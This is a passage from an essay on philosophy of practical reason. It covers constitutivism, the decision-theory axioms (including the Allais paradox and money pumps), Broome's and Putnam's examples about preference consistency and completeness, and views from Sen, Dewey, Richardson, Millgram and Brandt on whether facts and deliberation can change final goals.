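Even if Korsgaard's argument works, it shows only that some ends are required, not which ones. She tried to find the requirements in the nature of action. This approach is called constitutivism, the view that being an agent already commits a person to certain aims or principles.

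In *The Myth of Egoism*, Korsgaard compares the principles of practical reason with the rules of English grammar. People sometimes break these rules, but they have to be guided by them to be speaking English. Similarly, to will an end, and not merely wish for it, is to set yourself to bring it about, which involves committing yourself to the means. You can fail to keep this commitment, but if you always let fear, idleness or depression stop you, Korsgaard thinks you never really will anything. In her view, your desires then determine what you do, and there is no agent who decides.

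Korsgaard wants to support moral requirements in the same way. Kant distinguished hypothetical imperatives, such as "take the entrance exam if you intend to go to law school", from categorical imperatives, which apply whatever a person's ends are. Korsgaard thinks that to act is to determine yourself to act, and that the categorical imperative captures this because it requires you to give yourself a law. According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, by 2009 she regarded the instrumental principle as merely one aspect of a categorical requirement.

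The American philosopher David Velleman developed a less ambitious version by comparing action with belief. Beliefs aim at truth, and a thought that didn't aim at truth would be something else, such as a fantasy. So a false belief is mistaken by a standard that applies to every belief. Velleman thought that action also has an aim, which is to make sense to the person acting. Someone walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly can't remember what he is doing there will probably stop until he remembers. On Velleman's view, a reason for doing something is a consideration that would help it make sense to the person doing it.

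One difficulty for Korsgaard is that a person can sometimes ignore the instrumental principle without ceasing to be an agent. Finlay compares the principle to advice to brush your teeth, which you can safely ignore on many occasions. So the threat of losing her agency doesn't give the woman on the sofa a reason to renew her passport *this* afternoon.

In 2006, the philosopher David Enoch raised a more general objection. Suppose that nobody counts as an agent unless they have certain aims. Someone could reply that he doesn't mind being a "shmagent", someone very like an agent but without those aims. Enoch compared agency with chess. You may not really be playing chess unless you are trying to checkmate your opponent, but that gives you a reason to try only if you have a reason to play. Likewise, the aims of agency give us reasons only if we have a reason to be agents, and that reason seems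 to have to come from somewhere other than agency. Finlay also asks why we shouldn't give up the kind of self that Korsgaard describes, and mentions that many existentialists and Buddhists think we should.

Constitutivists reply that we can't step outside agency the way we can leave a game of chess. A person who asks whether he has reason to be an agent is already deliberating about what to do, which only agents do. So if the shmagent asks for a reason, he is an agent, and if he doesn't, he hasn't raised a question that anyone needs to answer.

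Enoch didn't think this was enough, because we might be unable to escape an aim that we have no reason to have. Suppose a prisoner has to play chess for the rest of his life and can't help trying to win. He can still wonder whether there is any point in winning. The constitutivist can answer that the prisoner has other standards by which to judge chess, whereas we have no standards for judging what to do except those that come with deliberating. That is a fair reply if the standards do come with deliberating, since we can't assess all our standards for belief from outside either.

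But the reply works only for aims that nobody can deliberate without, and these don't seem to rule out many goals. The madman who wants to start a nuclear war can deliberate, take the means to his end and understand exactly what he is doing. To show that his goal conflicts with his own agency, a constitutivist has to argue that agents are committed to something more, such as acting only on principles that everyone could follow. But the madman seems to act without this commitment, which makes it harder to believe that agency requires it.

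## What consistency demands of preferences

Even if reason can't assess a single goal, it might be able to assess a set of goals. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), John Broome distinguished extreme Humeans from moderate ones. Both agree with Hume that no preference is irrational on its own, but only moderate Humeans think some preferences are irrational in combination. On the moderate view, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water can't rationally prefer water to tea. Decision theory is the most precise account of which combinations are irrational.

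### The four axioms

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known version of decision theory in the 1940s. It deals with preferences between lotteries, which give each of several outcomes a certain probability. An outcome that is sure to happen counts as a lottery too. The theory has four axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, a person either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
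- **Transitivity:** if she likes *A* at least as much as *B*, and *B* at least as much as *C*, then she likes *A* at least as much as *C*.
- **Continuity:** if she prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, then there is some probability *p* at which she is indifferent between getting *B* for certain and a lottery with a chance *p* of *A* and a chance 1 − *p* of *C*.
- **Independence:** if she prefers *A* to *B*, she still prefers *A* when we mix each of them, in the same proportion, with a third lottery *C*.

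Continuity is more demanding than it looks. It requires someone who prefers £2 to £1, and £1 to death, to accept some tiny risk of death for the extra pound. This is less strange than it sounds, because plenty of people would cross a road to save a pound, and crossing a road carries a small risk of death.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if we can give each outcome a number, called its utility, so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. LessWrong's *VNM Theorem* calls rational decision making "best-average-case decision making".

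Suppose Priya would rather spend a week in Lisbon than in Leeds, and a week in Leeds than at work. We can give Lisbon a utility of 1 and work a utility of 0, since the ends of the scale are arbitrary, as on a thermometer. If Priya is indifferent between Leeds and a gamble with a 70% chance of Lisbon and a 30% chance of work, then Leeds has a utility of 0.7. We can now work out what she must prefer in other cases. An even chance of Lisbon or work has an expected utility of 0.5. An 80% chance of Leeds and a 20% chance of work has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so she must prefer the second gamble.

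The theorem doesn't imply that Priya does these sums, or that utility is a quantity of pleasure. In *John Broome* (2023), an annotated list of his publications, Broome complains that people use "utility" both for what is good for a person and for a number that represents her preferences. He thinks they should use it only for the number.

The numbers come from Priya's preferences, so she can't use them to decide what to prefer. If she liked work best and Lisbon least, we could reverse the scale. Hume's man can also satisfy all four axioms, as long as he gives an unscratched finger a higher utility than the rest of the world.

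In *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, Piper (1988) argues that this neutrality causes trouble for philosophers, such as John Rawls and David Gauthier, who try to justify a moral theory by showing that a rational person would choose it whatever her ends were. If the theory serves whatever ends a person has, it serves immoral ones too, which is a strange way to justify a morality. If these philosophers exclude immoral ends by assuming that the person is benevolent, their argument no longer applies to everyone.

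Not everyone accepts the axioms, either. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, discuss the economist Maurice Allais's argument against independence. Allais imagined two choices, with prizes in millions of francs:

| | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | 100 for certain | 10% chance of 500, 89% chance of 100, 1% chance of nothing |
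| Choice 2 | 11% chance of 100, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of 500, otherwise nothing |

Allais thought it was reasonable to take the certain 100 million in the first choice and the chance of 500 million in the second. But no utilities fit both preferences. Let the utility of winning nothing be 0. Preferring the certain 100 million means that *u*(100) > 0.10*u*(500) + 0.89*u*(100), and subtracting 0.89*u*(100) from both sides gives 0.11*u*(100) > 0.10*u*(500). The second preference contradicts this, because it means that 0.10*u*(500) > 0.11*u*(100).

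Allais defended these preferences by pointing out that a 1% chance of nothing matters a great deal when the alternative is certain wealth, but very little when you will probably get nothing anyway. Some philosophers agree that such preferences can be rational. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak defends a theory on which people can rationally consider the overall riskiness of a lottery, against critics who think only people who maximise expected utility are rational.

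### The money pump

Transitivity is harder to give up. Suppose Dora owns painting *A* and has £10. She prefers *C* to *A*, *B* to *C*, and *A* to *B*, and in each case she would pay up to £2 to swap. A dealer who owns the other two paintings offers her three swaps at £1 each:

1. She swaps *A* for *C* and has £9 left.
2. She swaps *C* for *B* and has £8 left.
3. She swaps *B* for *A* and has £7 left.

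Dora now has the painting she started with and is £3 poorer. She would rather have *A* and £10 than *A* and £7, so she has done badly by her own standards, even though she preferred each swap to keeping what she had. We can see this without knowing anything about the paintings.

Dora might avoid the loss by thinking ahead. Suppose the dealer will leave for good as soon as she refuses an offer. She can see that if she accepts the second swap, she will want the third too and end up with *A* and £7. If she refuses the second swap, she keeps *C* and £9, which she prefers. So she will swap once and stop.

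But thinking ahead doesn't always help, as the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in 2000. Suppose the dealer will visit three times whatever she does, and will always offer the painting she prefers to the one she has. She knows she will accept on the last visit, whichever painting she has by then. Working backwards, she can tell that she will accept on the second visit as well. So if she refuses the first swap, she will make the other two and end up with *B* and £8. If she accepts all three, she gets *A* and £7. She would pay up to £2 to have *A* instead of *B*, so she accepts all three, knowing that she will lose £3.

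Most people never meet a dealer like this, so the money pump can't by itself show that cyclic preferences are irrational. But Dora would have a problem even without him, because if she could pick one of the three paintings for free, she would prefer another to whichever one she picked.

The pump also doesn't show which of Dora's preferences is at fault. She could escape it by reversing any one of them, just as someone who isn't taking the means to an end can become coherent by giving up the end. Even if the reversal made the ugliest painting her favorite, the dealer could no longer exploit her.

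### Maurice and the mountains

Broome argued that moderate Humeans aren't entitled to the transitivity axiom. His example is Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences look just like Dora's cycle.

However, Maurice has an explanation, which Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out in detail. If Maurice stays at home when he could have gone mountaineering, he will look like a coward. If he stays at home when he could have gone to Rome, he won't. So he says that these are two different outcomes, and that he ranks his options like this:

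1. Staying at home after refusing Rome
2. Visiting Rome
3. Going mountaineering
4. Staying at home after refusing the mountains

This ranking fits all three of his preferences, and it has no cycle in it.

Sometimes this kind of move is clearly right. The economist Amartya Sen imagined a guest whose host lets him choose between two desserts and keeps the other for herself. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, an orange over a small apple, and the small apple over the big one. He makes the last choice because he thinks it would be rude to take the big apple and leave his host the small one.

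But Broome asked of such redescriptions, "Where will it all end?" If Maurice and the guest may redescribe their options, Dora can too. She can say that "*C* after refusing *A*" is a different outcome from "*C* after refusing *B*", and so on. Her three choices then involve six outcomes, each of which appears in only one choice. Any ranking that puts the three outcomes she chose above the three she refused will fit her choices. This works for any choices between pairs, so transitivity no longer rules anything out.

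Dora has to rank some pairs of these outcomes that she could never choose between. Maurice, for example, has to rank staying at home having refused Rome against staying at home having refused the mountains, but nobody can offer him that choice. Broome called preferences "practical" when the person could actually choose between the options. The axioms can still restrict Maurice's other preferences, but they allow any pattern of practical ones.

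To avoid this result, we have to limit the differences that count. Broome suggested two ways to do it:

- We could say that two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.
- We could let people distinguish outcomes however they like, but require them to be indifferent between two outcomes unless the difference makes a preference rational.

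Suppose it isn't rational to mind looking like a coward. On the first proposal, Maurice has only one way of staying at home, so his preferences are cyclic after all. On the second, he has two, but he must be indifferent between them. He prefers mountaineering to staying at home after refusing the mountains, so he must also prefer mountaineering to staying at home after refusing Rome. But he prefers staying at home after refusing Rome to going there, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering, so his preferences are again cyclic.

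Both proposals therefore depend on judging whether a preference is rational on its own, which a Humean can't do. Broome concluded that a moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

Baccelli and Mongin, who aren't trying to refute Hume, also think that redescribing outcomes saves some axioms only trivially. It doesn't always save them. Someone who makes Allais's choices could say that getting nothing is worse after turning down a certain 100 million, because of the regret. When Baccelli and Mongin developed this idea using existing theories of regret and disappointment, they found that it could either keep the independence axiom or produce Allais's choices, but not both.

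### What the Humean can say

A Humean would naturally reply that what matters is whether *Maurice* cares about the difference, not whether caring about it is rational. James Dreier defended a version of this reply in 1996. He would ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering because of how it compares with staying at home in particular. If Maurice simply hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, he is irrational. If he does care about not refusing the mountains, he should rank staying at home after refusing Rome above going mountaineering, even though he could never face that choice. Dreier thought this further preference would show that Maurice was rational.

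Mamou thinks Dreier's test picks out the wrong people. He imagines Mauricette, who has the same cycle of preferences for a different reason. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she gets homesick. She doesn't seem irrational, yet we have no reason to think she would rather stay at home after refusing Rome than go to the mountains, so she may well fail Dreier's test.

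This is a problem for the test but not for the idea behind it. Mauricette cares about the difference between two ways of visiting Rome, so we should have asked her about those. Mamou's own, more general reply to Broome is that decision theorists assume the description of a choice includes everything relevant to the person making it. A Humean can therefore accept Maurice's redescription if Maurice minds refusing the mountains, and reject it if he doesn't, without calling any preference irrational.

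Philip Pettit had made a related suggestion in 1991. He thought that people want outcomes because of their properties. John may want to go to the cinema because he would enjoy the film, but also not want to go because going would disappoint his mother. On this view, two outcomes are different for John if they differ in some property that matters to him.

This reply works only if caring about a difference involves more than choosing in a circle. Otherwise Dora's choices would prove that she cared about which painting she had refused, and transitivity would again rule nothing out. But we usually have other evidence of what people care about. Maurice may blush when someone mentions the Alps, or hide the invitation from his friends. If Dora feels nothing of the kind and is surprised when we point out the cycle, a Humean can say that her preferences are inconsistent and his are not.

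The harder case is someone who sincerely cares about something silly. Suppose Felix makes the same choices as Dora, but only because he is ashamed to take *B* when he could have had *A*, whose title is one letter longer. A Humean has to say that Felix is as consistent as Maurice. Broome can say that the length of a title is no reason to prefer one painting to another, and that Felix's preferences are therefore as irrational as Dora's. So Broome hasn't shown that moderate Humeans can't criticise anyone's practical preferences, but they can only criticise preferences that don't fit with what the person already cares about.

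### Theresa's choice

Putnam objected to the completeness axiom. He imagined a woman called Theresa who is torn between a life of sensual pleasure and an ascetic religious life. If she chose the sensual life, she would rather have *A* as her lover than *B*, who is slightly plainer and less responsive. But she doesn't prefer either version of the sensual life to the religious one, or the religious one to either of them.

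The completeness axiom then implies that Theresa is indifferent. But someone who is indifferent would be happy to toss a coin, whereas Theresa cares very much which option she gets and hasn't decided. We can also tell indifference from indecision by slightly improving one of the options. If Theresa were indifferent between life with *B* and the religious life, swapping *B* for the more attractive *A* should settle the matter, but it doesn't.

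This makes sense only if a preference is more than a choice, because Theresa has to live some way or other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists think of a preference as a kind of judgement that explains a person's choices.

Putnam considered an argument that Theresa is irrational. A decision theorist tells her that since she has no preference between life with *A* and the religious life, she can't complain if he gives her the religious life instead of *A*. She also has no preference between the religious life and life with *B*, so she can't complain if he then gives her *B*. He has now moved her from *A* to *B*, which she likes less, and she had no objection to either step.

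Putnam answered that Theresa *can* complain, because she wants a life, sensual or religious, that she has chosen for herself. If the decision theorist chooses for her, she gets neither of the lives she was considering. Putnam thought economists miss this because they treat ways of life as commodities, which are worth the same to a person however she gets them.

An economist who heard this argument told Putnam that it was irrational for Theresa to care so much about choosing for herself. If something in her already determines what she will decide, the economist argued, then she has a preference and just doesn't know it yet. Otherwise, some accidental feature of her surroundings will settle the choice, and she has no reason to mind if a decision theorist settles it instead. Putnam pointed out that economists are supposed to be neutral about values, but this one was calling a particular value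 irrational.

He also had a more direct answer. In a second version of the story, Theresa is a doctor who must choose between becoming a wealthy specialist and working in a poor community in India. She wants to have *reasons* for the life she leads, and she can't get them from a coin. Putnam could toss a coin to decide whether to go to the cinema or prepare tomorrow's class. But he couldn't decide by tossing a coin whether to sincerely believe that it would be irresponsible to turn up unprepared. He added that without such reasons, Theresa might not have the strength to keep going in a remote village. (Putnam went on to connect this with Bernard Williams's doubts about external reasons.)

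This is a good defence of Theresa, but it makes the same move as Maurice. Putnam says that a religious life she chose is a different outcome from one that someone gave her, so Broome's question about which differences count applies to him too. Putnam can answer it more easily than a Humean, because he can say that it is reasonable to care about choosing how to live and unreasonable to care about the length of a painting's title.

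### Choices that anyone could make

Putnam's answer doesn't cover every case. Suppose a hospital manager has to spend a gift on either a scanner or a garden for dying patients, and she can't rank them. She wants whatever is best for the patients and would be happy to let her deputy decide. She does prefer a scanner with a five-year guarantee to the same scanner without one. A supplier could use the decision theorist's argument to move her from the scanner with the guarantee to the garden, and from the garden to the scanner without the guarantee. Because she would have let her deputy decide, she can't reply that she wanted to choose for herself.

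She has a simpler reply, which Theresa can also give. Having no preference between the garden and the cheaper scanner *allows* her to swap them but doesn't require her to. She remembers that she could have had the guarantee, so she can keep the garden and avoid ending up with something worse than she started with. Dora can't protect herself so easily, because she would have to refuse a swap that she prefers.

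A drawback of this reply is that a second manager who had the garden from the beginning could accept the cheaper scanner, while the first should refuse it, even though they have the same preferences and the same options from now on. Some people object that only the future should matter to a rational choice. But it doesn't seem irrational to keep track of what you have already given up, particularly if someone is trying to talk you out of what you have bit by bit.

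Many philosophers deny that rationality requires complete preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their reason is that rationality constrains the judgements people hold but doesn't require them to hold a judgement about everything. *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2018) likewise treats consistency and completeness as different types of requirement.

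Most decision theorists accept Richard Jeffrey's weaker condition, that it should be *possible* to fill the gaps in a person's preferences without breaking the other rules. Theresa meets this condition because her preferences would be transitive whether she put the religious life above both lovers, below both or between them. Dora doesn't, because her preferences already form a cycle, and adding more can't remove it.

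*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) gives a newer argument on the other side. It relies on a principle called Negative Dominance, which is roughly that one lottery can be better than another only if it offers some chance of a better outcome. Incomplete preferences can conflict with a similar principle. Suppose Theresa scores lives for pleasure and for devotion, and prefers one life to another only if it scores higher on both. A moderate life scores 4 on each. A lottery gives her an even chance of a sensual life, which scores 10 and 0, or a religious life, which scores 0 and 10. The lottery's average score is 5 on each, so if she compares lotteries by their averages, she prefers it to the moderate life, even though she doesn't prefer either of its possible outcomes to the moderate life.

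That is an odd combination, but Theresa could avoid it without ranking the three lives. She could refuse to judge lotteries by their average scores, since the average describes a life she has no chance of living.

Broome thinks that in cases like Theresa's, it is vague which option is better. Sometimes neither of two colour patches seems redder than the other, but they don't seem equally red either, because "redder" has no precise boundary. He thinks "better" works the same way, though he admits that his general arguments for this aren't conclusive. If he is right, there may be no fact about which life is better for Theresa, in which case she would have to choose without one however long she thought about it.

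## How facts and deliberation can change final goals

A person's preferences can be consistent and still depend on mistakes about the world. When Robbins said there was no room for argument about the morality of charging interest, he assumed that no fact could change the mind of anyone who understood the question. Amartya Sen (1967) asked in *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments* how Robbins could know this.

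### Basic and non-basic judgements

Sen called a value judgement *basic* for a person if no conceivable change in their factual beliefs would make them revise it, and *non-basic* otherwise. Suppose someone says that a country is better off economically whenever its national income rises. Sen would ask whether they would still say so if the poor had become poorer and the rich a lot richer. If they wouldn't, the judgement is non-basic for them.

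His main example was about the money supply. A minister might think the government should never let the money supply grow faster than national output, because she believes this causes inflation. If economists convince her that it doesn't, she has no reason to keep her rule. She may fall back on the judgement that the government shouldn't do anything that causes inflation, but that judgement might also rest on a factual belief. Perhaps she objects to inflation because it makes pensioners poorer. If pensions rose with prices, she might not mind inflation, and she would fall back on the judgement that the government shouldn't make pensioners poorer. She might revise that too if she learned that most pensioners were much richer than the workers who support them.

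Sen used such examples against the positivist A. J. Ayer, who held that reasons can't support a value judgement either logically or scientifically. The minister and the economists can have a scientific discussion about her rule, because she holds it for a reason that science can test. Sen added that people with only basic value judgements would need no facts to answer any moral question they could answer, and that such people seem to be rare.

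A positivist could accept this much. Putnam points out that Hans Reichenbach, another positivist, thought that people can argue rationally about what follows from their basic imperatives, though not about the imperatives themselves. But Sen also argued that we can never show that a value judgement is basic, because we would have to rule out every conceivable change in belief that would make someone give it up. We can show that the minister's rule is non-basic by finding just one such change in her beliefs.

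Asking a person whether any fact could change his goal doesn't tell us whether one could. A pacifist may say that nothing could make him accept killing a human being. He has thought about war and self-defence, but perhaps not about a driver trapped in a burning lorry who begs a policeman to shoot him. If this doesn't change his mind, some other case might. So when two people disagree about charging interest, Robbins can't assume that they have run out of relevant facts. One may object only because moneylenders ruin poor farmers, and may have no objection to mortgages.

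This doesn't prove that every fundamental goal is open to criticism. The pacifist's judgement may be basic even though nobody can show that it is. If so, no new fact will change his mind, and Sen's argument gives us no other way to criticise him.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in "Facts and Principles" (2003) that some principles don't depend on facts. Whenever a fact supports a principle, he thought, a further principle explains why that fact matters. The fact that printing money causes inflation supports the minister's rule only if inflation is bad. Cohen thought this chain of principles couldn't go on for ever, so anyone who is clear about what they believe and why must hold some principles whatever the facts are. Putnam would resist this conclusion, since he agreed with Dewey that a rational system of values doesn't need basic judgements. Values might support one another, so that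 none is basic. But Cohen could be right even if we can't identify a basic judgement.

Sen's definition also concerns what would make people change their minds, not whether they would be right to. Someone might give up a value judgement after learning that a film star rejects it. The judgement is then non-basic, even though the film star's opinion doesn't show that anything was wrong with it.

Still, Sen's argument undermines Robbins's assumption that people who disagree about ends have nothing factual to discuss, because even a final goal can be non-basic. Suppose a man keeps his late father's workshop exactly as it was, simply to honour him and not to achieve anything further. Then he learns that his father informed on the neighbours to the secret police, and he no longer wants to honour him. Hume could accept this example, since the man's wish rested on a false belief about his father.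 So people can accept the fact/value dichotomy and still agree that facts can count against some final goals.

### Dewey on what ends cost and bring

John Dewey went further, arguing that we can't properly judge whether an end is worth having until we know what we must give up for it and what else it will bring. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he illustrated this with Charles Lamb's comic story about the invention of roast pork, *A Dissertation upon Roast Pig*. In the story, people in ancient China ate their meat raw until a boy accidentally burned down his father's cottage with some piglets inside. He burned his fingers touching one, put them in his mouth and found the taste delicious. Soon people were burning down their houses whenever they wanted roast pork.

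Dewey argued that if ends had value apart from the means to them, there would be nothing ridiculous about the people in the story burning down their houses to roast pork, since they got what they wanted. But an instrumentalist can explain why their behaviour is ridiculous. They also want somewhere to live, and they could have cooked the pig over a small fire. The story shows that it is foolish to pursue one goal without considering the others, but it doesn't show that anyone should stop wanting roast pork.

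The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* gives the example of a woman walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to reach across is narrow at one end, she has bad balance, and there is a hungry-looking bear on the other side. She decides that getting to the lake isn't so attractive after all. An instrumentalist can say that she just wanted to avoid injury more than she wanted to see the lake.

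Like the nurses who valued the patients' comfort, the woman relies on a value she isn't questioning. Dewey thought she could question it another time, perhaps because of what happened when she acted on it.

Dewey's view is more convincing when a person ends up with a new final goal. Suppose Ines takes a job looking after an old man to pay for a climbing trip to Patagonia. She grows fond of him. By the time she has saved enough, he is dying, and she puts off the trip to stay with him. She began caring for him as a means to the trip, but now she wants to do it for its own sake.

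A follower of Hume might reply that Ines was pursuing a deeper goal all along. Perhaps she always wanted to feel needed, and discovered that looking after someone satisfied that desire better than climbing did. Putnam called this kind of reply "a priori psychology", meaning that people make it without looking for evidence.

Ines's friends might remember that she only enjoyed climbing when she was leading beginners, which would be evidence that she already wanted to feel needed. But if nothing in her past suggests this desire, the Humean can't insist that she must have had it. He could appeal to a more general goal, such as wanting a satisfying life, but that would explain her choice equally well if she had left the old man and gone to Patagonia.

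Putnam's answer doesn't settle the matter in Dewey's favour, because a Humean doesn't have to claim a deeper goal. He can say that Ines's fondness for the old man just grew, as a taste for olives might. Hume knew that people's desires change, but he denied that reasoning could show that the new desires were better than the old. Dewey therefore has to explain what makes a change an improvement.

In *A Defence of a Rationalist Conception of Practical Reason*, Yehezkel (2017) tries to show that reason can reject an end without appealing to another desire. His example is Naomi, who wants to eat ice cream but doesn't intend to because she is on a diet. Yehezkel accepts that this doesn't refute instrumentalism, since one of Naomi's two goals may outweigh the other. But he argues that even a person with only one desire could want to do something without intending to do it, and that we can explain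 this only if reason can reject ends. However, even if such a person can decide not to act on her only desire, it doesn't follow that she could have a good reason not to act on it.

The philosopher Herbert Marcuse raised a more troubling objection in his review of Dewey's book. Dewey had held that desires are reasonable if people form them in light of existing conditions and likely consequences, and unreasonable if they don't. Marcuse thought the desires behind fascism could pass this test. Fascists had considered their resources and the risks, and had often succeeded. The people who fought for freedom in fascist countries looked unreasonable by comparison, because almost all the likely consequences counted against them.

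Dewey answered that people should also examine where their values come from. If they learned that their society's values had served a small group by limiting what everyone else could want and do, he thought they would surely revise those values. Marcuse replied that this is far from obvious. Many ordinary people had wanted protection, power over a helpless enemy and relief from having to think for themselves, and fascism gave them these things. He concluded that Dewey was assuming from the start that freedom is better than its opposite.

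Dewey can admit this, because he thinks all inquiry relies on some values. Someone who already cares about freedom may give up an ambition when they discover how many people it would oppress. But if a committed fascist knows his ambition would oppress people and is pleased by that, Dewey's method has to start from something else the fascist cares about, and there may not be enough to start from.

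### Making a vague goal specific

Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about what leads to their ends, not about the ends themselves. A doctor, for example, doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. In "Deliberation Is of Ends" (1962), Aurel Kolnai argued that people do deliberate about ends, because most serious decisions involve several ends that matter to them. In the 1970s, David Wiggins argued that Aristotle had been misunderstood, because his phrase for what leads to an end also covers what would count as achieving it. Henry Richardson developed this idea into a theory of deliberation in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994).

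Suppose Helen, a nurse who has just retired, wants to do something useful. This is a final goal, but it is too vague to act on.

1. A charity invites her to join its board, where she could influence the treatment of thousands of patients. She turns it down. She realises that she wants to be useful to people she will get to know.
2. A hospice then asks her to spend five nights a week with dying patients. This fits her goal better, but she would hardly see her husband, who is ill himself. She doesn't want to be useful in a way that means neglecting him.
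3. She decides to drive patients to their hospital appointments two days a week.

Helen now has the more specific goal of helping particular people face to face without neglecting her family. Driving patients is one way of being useful, not a means to being useful in the way that buying petrol is a means to driving them. Richardson thought we should judge a specification like this by how well it fits with a person's other aims and convictions, including whether they help to explain and support one another.

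An instrumentalist could say that Helen has only discovered what she wanted all along. That may be true of some people, but perhaps nothing about Helen settled in advance whether being useful meant knowing the people she helped. If so, her original goal can't make one specification of it better than another. Putnam raises a similar problem in a note about Bernard Williams, who counted making an end more specific as an ordinary kind of deliberation. If unnoticed features of a person's surroundings decide which specification they reach, it is unclear why we should call the result a better account of what they already wanted.

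Richardson can answer that Helen's reasoning relies largely on her other aims. Her love for her husband counts against working five nights a week, even though she wasn't thinking about him when she decided to be useful. This shows that people can reason about what a final goal should include, but not that they can tell good goals from bad ones in this way. A man who wants revenge can also work out that he would rather humiliate his enemy in public than hurt him in private, and this may fit well with everything else he wants.

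### Learning what is worth wanting

Helen could also be wrong about what she would find worthwhile. Elijah Millgram's dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991), describes several ways people can reason about what to want. They may learn what the things they desire are like, and find that they can't have them together. Love and friendship can also give them reason to adjust their ends. And they can find out what is desirable for its own sake by attending to what pleases them. Millgram developed this last idea in *Practical Induction* (1997), where he argued that people learn what matters from experience, much as they learn what the world is like.

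For example, Helen may have expected to enjoy her conversations with the patients. After a month she notices that they are often tired and don't want to talk, but that she feels oddly content driving them home in silence. On Millgram's view, her pleasure is evidence that keeping someone company is worth doing, and she can use it in later decisions. She might agree to sit with a neighbour who is recovering from an operation, although she has never done that before.

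A Humean could say that Helen has learned only a fact about herself, that she likes keeping people company. Millgram needs her pleasure to be a sign that the activity is *worth* something, and such signs can mislead, as when Marcuse's fascists enjoyed having power over helpless people. Millgram can allow that pleasure sometimes misleads, as eyesight does, but people correct their eyesight by looking again or asking somebody else. A bully who looks again may enjoy himself just as much. To correct him, we would have to appeal to other experiences, such as his victim's, and he may not care about those.

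### Full information

Another approach is to ask what people would want if they knew all the relevant facts. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive or arise from "cognitive psychotherapy". In this process, a person repeatedly calls to mind all the available information that bears on the desire, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, without anyone praising or criticising their desires.

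Suppose a dog bit a boy when he was four, and as an adult he still wants to keep away from all dogs. Each time he meets one, he vividly reminds himself how rarely dogs bite, and his aversion fades. Brandt would then call the aversion irrational. He thought someone who grew up poor might likewise be irrational in wanting far more money than they could ever enjoy. Brandt's approach should appeal to followers of Hume, because it offers a way to criticise final goals using only facts and psychology.

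Picturing facts vividly can change a desire without giving anyone a reason to change it. If you pictured in detail what was happening in everyone's stomach at a dinner party, you might lose the desire to eat with your friends. An honest official who kept imagining everything he could buy with a bribe might start to want one. Allan Gibbard raised cases like these against Brandt. It doesn't seem irrational to enjoy dinner with friends or to refuse bribes, even if these desires would fade if we pictured the facts this vividly.

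Some irrational desires also pass Brandt's test. The man who is terrified of a harmless spider might remind himself of the facts every day for years and still want desperately to get away from it. By Brandt's definition, his desire is rational because reminding himself of the facts hasn't removed it.

Wallace and Kiesewetter describe reasoning as inferring some attitudes from others. Brandt's test doesn't guarantee that desires change through such inference rather than through a reaction like feeling sick at the sight of blood. David Velleman added that a fact can be represented vividly in more than one way. A photograph of an operation and a surgeon's description of it may give the same information but have opposite effects on someone deciding whether to study medicine. We need a standard other than the facts themselves to say which representation Brandt's patient should use.

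A fully informed person would have no desire to look at a map, but looking at one may still be good for someone who is lost. Railton's account of what was good for Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller, solves this problem by treating the informed self as an adviser to the actual one.

### Can anyone know all the lives they could lead?

Lonnie's adviser needs to know only about dehydration. But to advise someone on how to live, Railton's ideal adviser would have to compare all the lives that person could lead and know what it would be like to live each one. In the 1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued that nobody could do this.

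One of Sobel's examples is an Amish person who has hardly any experience of the modern world. Not knowing the alternatives is part of what this person's life is like, so an adviser who remembers living in New York can't experience it in the same way. Even if the adviser lived each life in turn and forgot it before starting the next, they would have to remember all the lives at the end to compare them, and the order in which the memories return may affect which life seems best.

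Rosati pointed out that a person's character also affects how a life seems to them. A shy man and an outgoing one can have quite different experiences at the same party. To know what it would be like to be outgoing, the shy man's adviser may need to become outgoing, and may then see the shy man's quiet evenings as dull. The adviser has no neutral character from which to compare the two lives. And if the adviser has changed so much, it isn't clear why the shy man should take the advice.

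Sobel also worried that the adviser might look down on the actual person. Someone who had known every possible pleasure and achievement might think of an ordinary life as we think of life after severe brain damage, and advise against living it at all.

These objections are very serious for the claim that full information *defines* what is good for a person, but they matter less if we only want to improve our goals. A student choosing between law and nursing can spend a week in a solicitor's office and a week on a ward. She won't learn what every possible life is like, but she may find that she has been imagining one of these jobs wrongly.

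Dewey would have agreed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that there is no such thing as complete information, because circumstances keep changing and people keep imagining new ways to live. He also thought that learning is part of what makes life good, so someone with nothing left to learn would be a strange guide to the good life. And he would have objected that if we change only a person's beliefs and leave their character as it is, we never ask whether it is good to be someone who wants such things. Answering that question requires values as well as facts, which goes beyond the kind of test Brandt proposed.

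### Would informed people agree?

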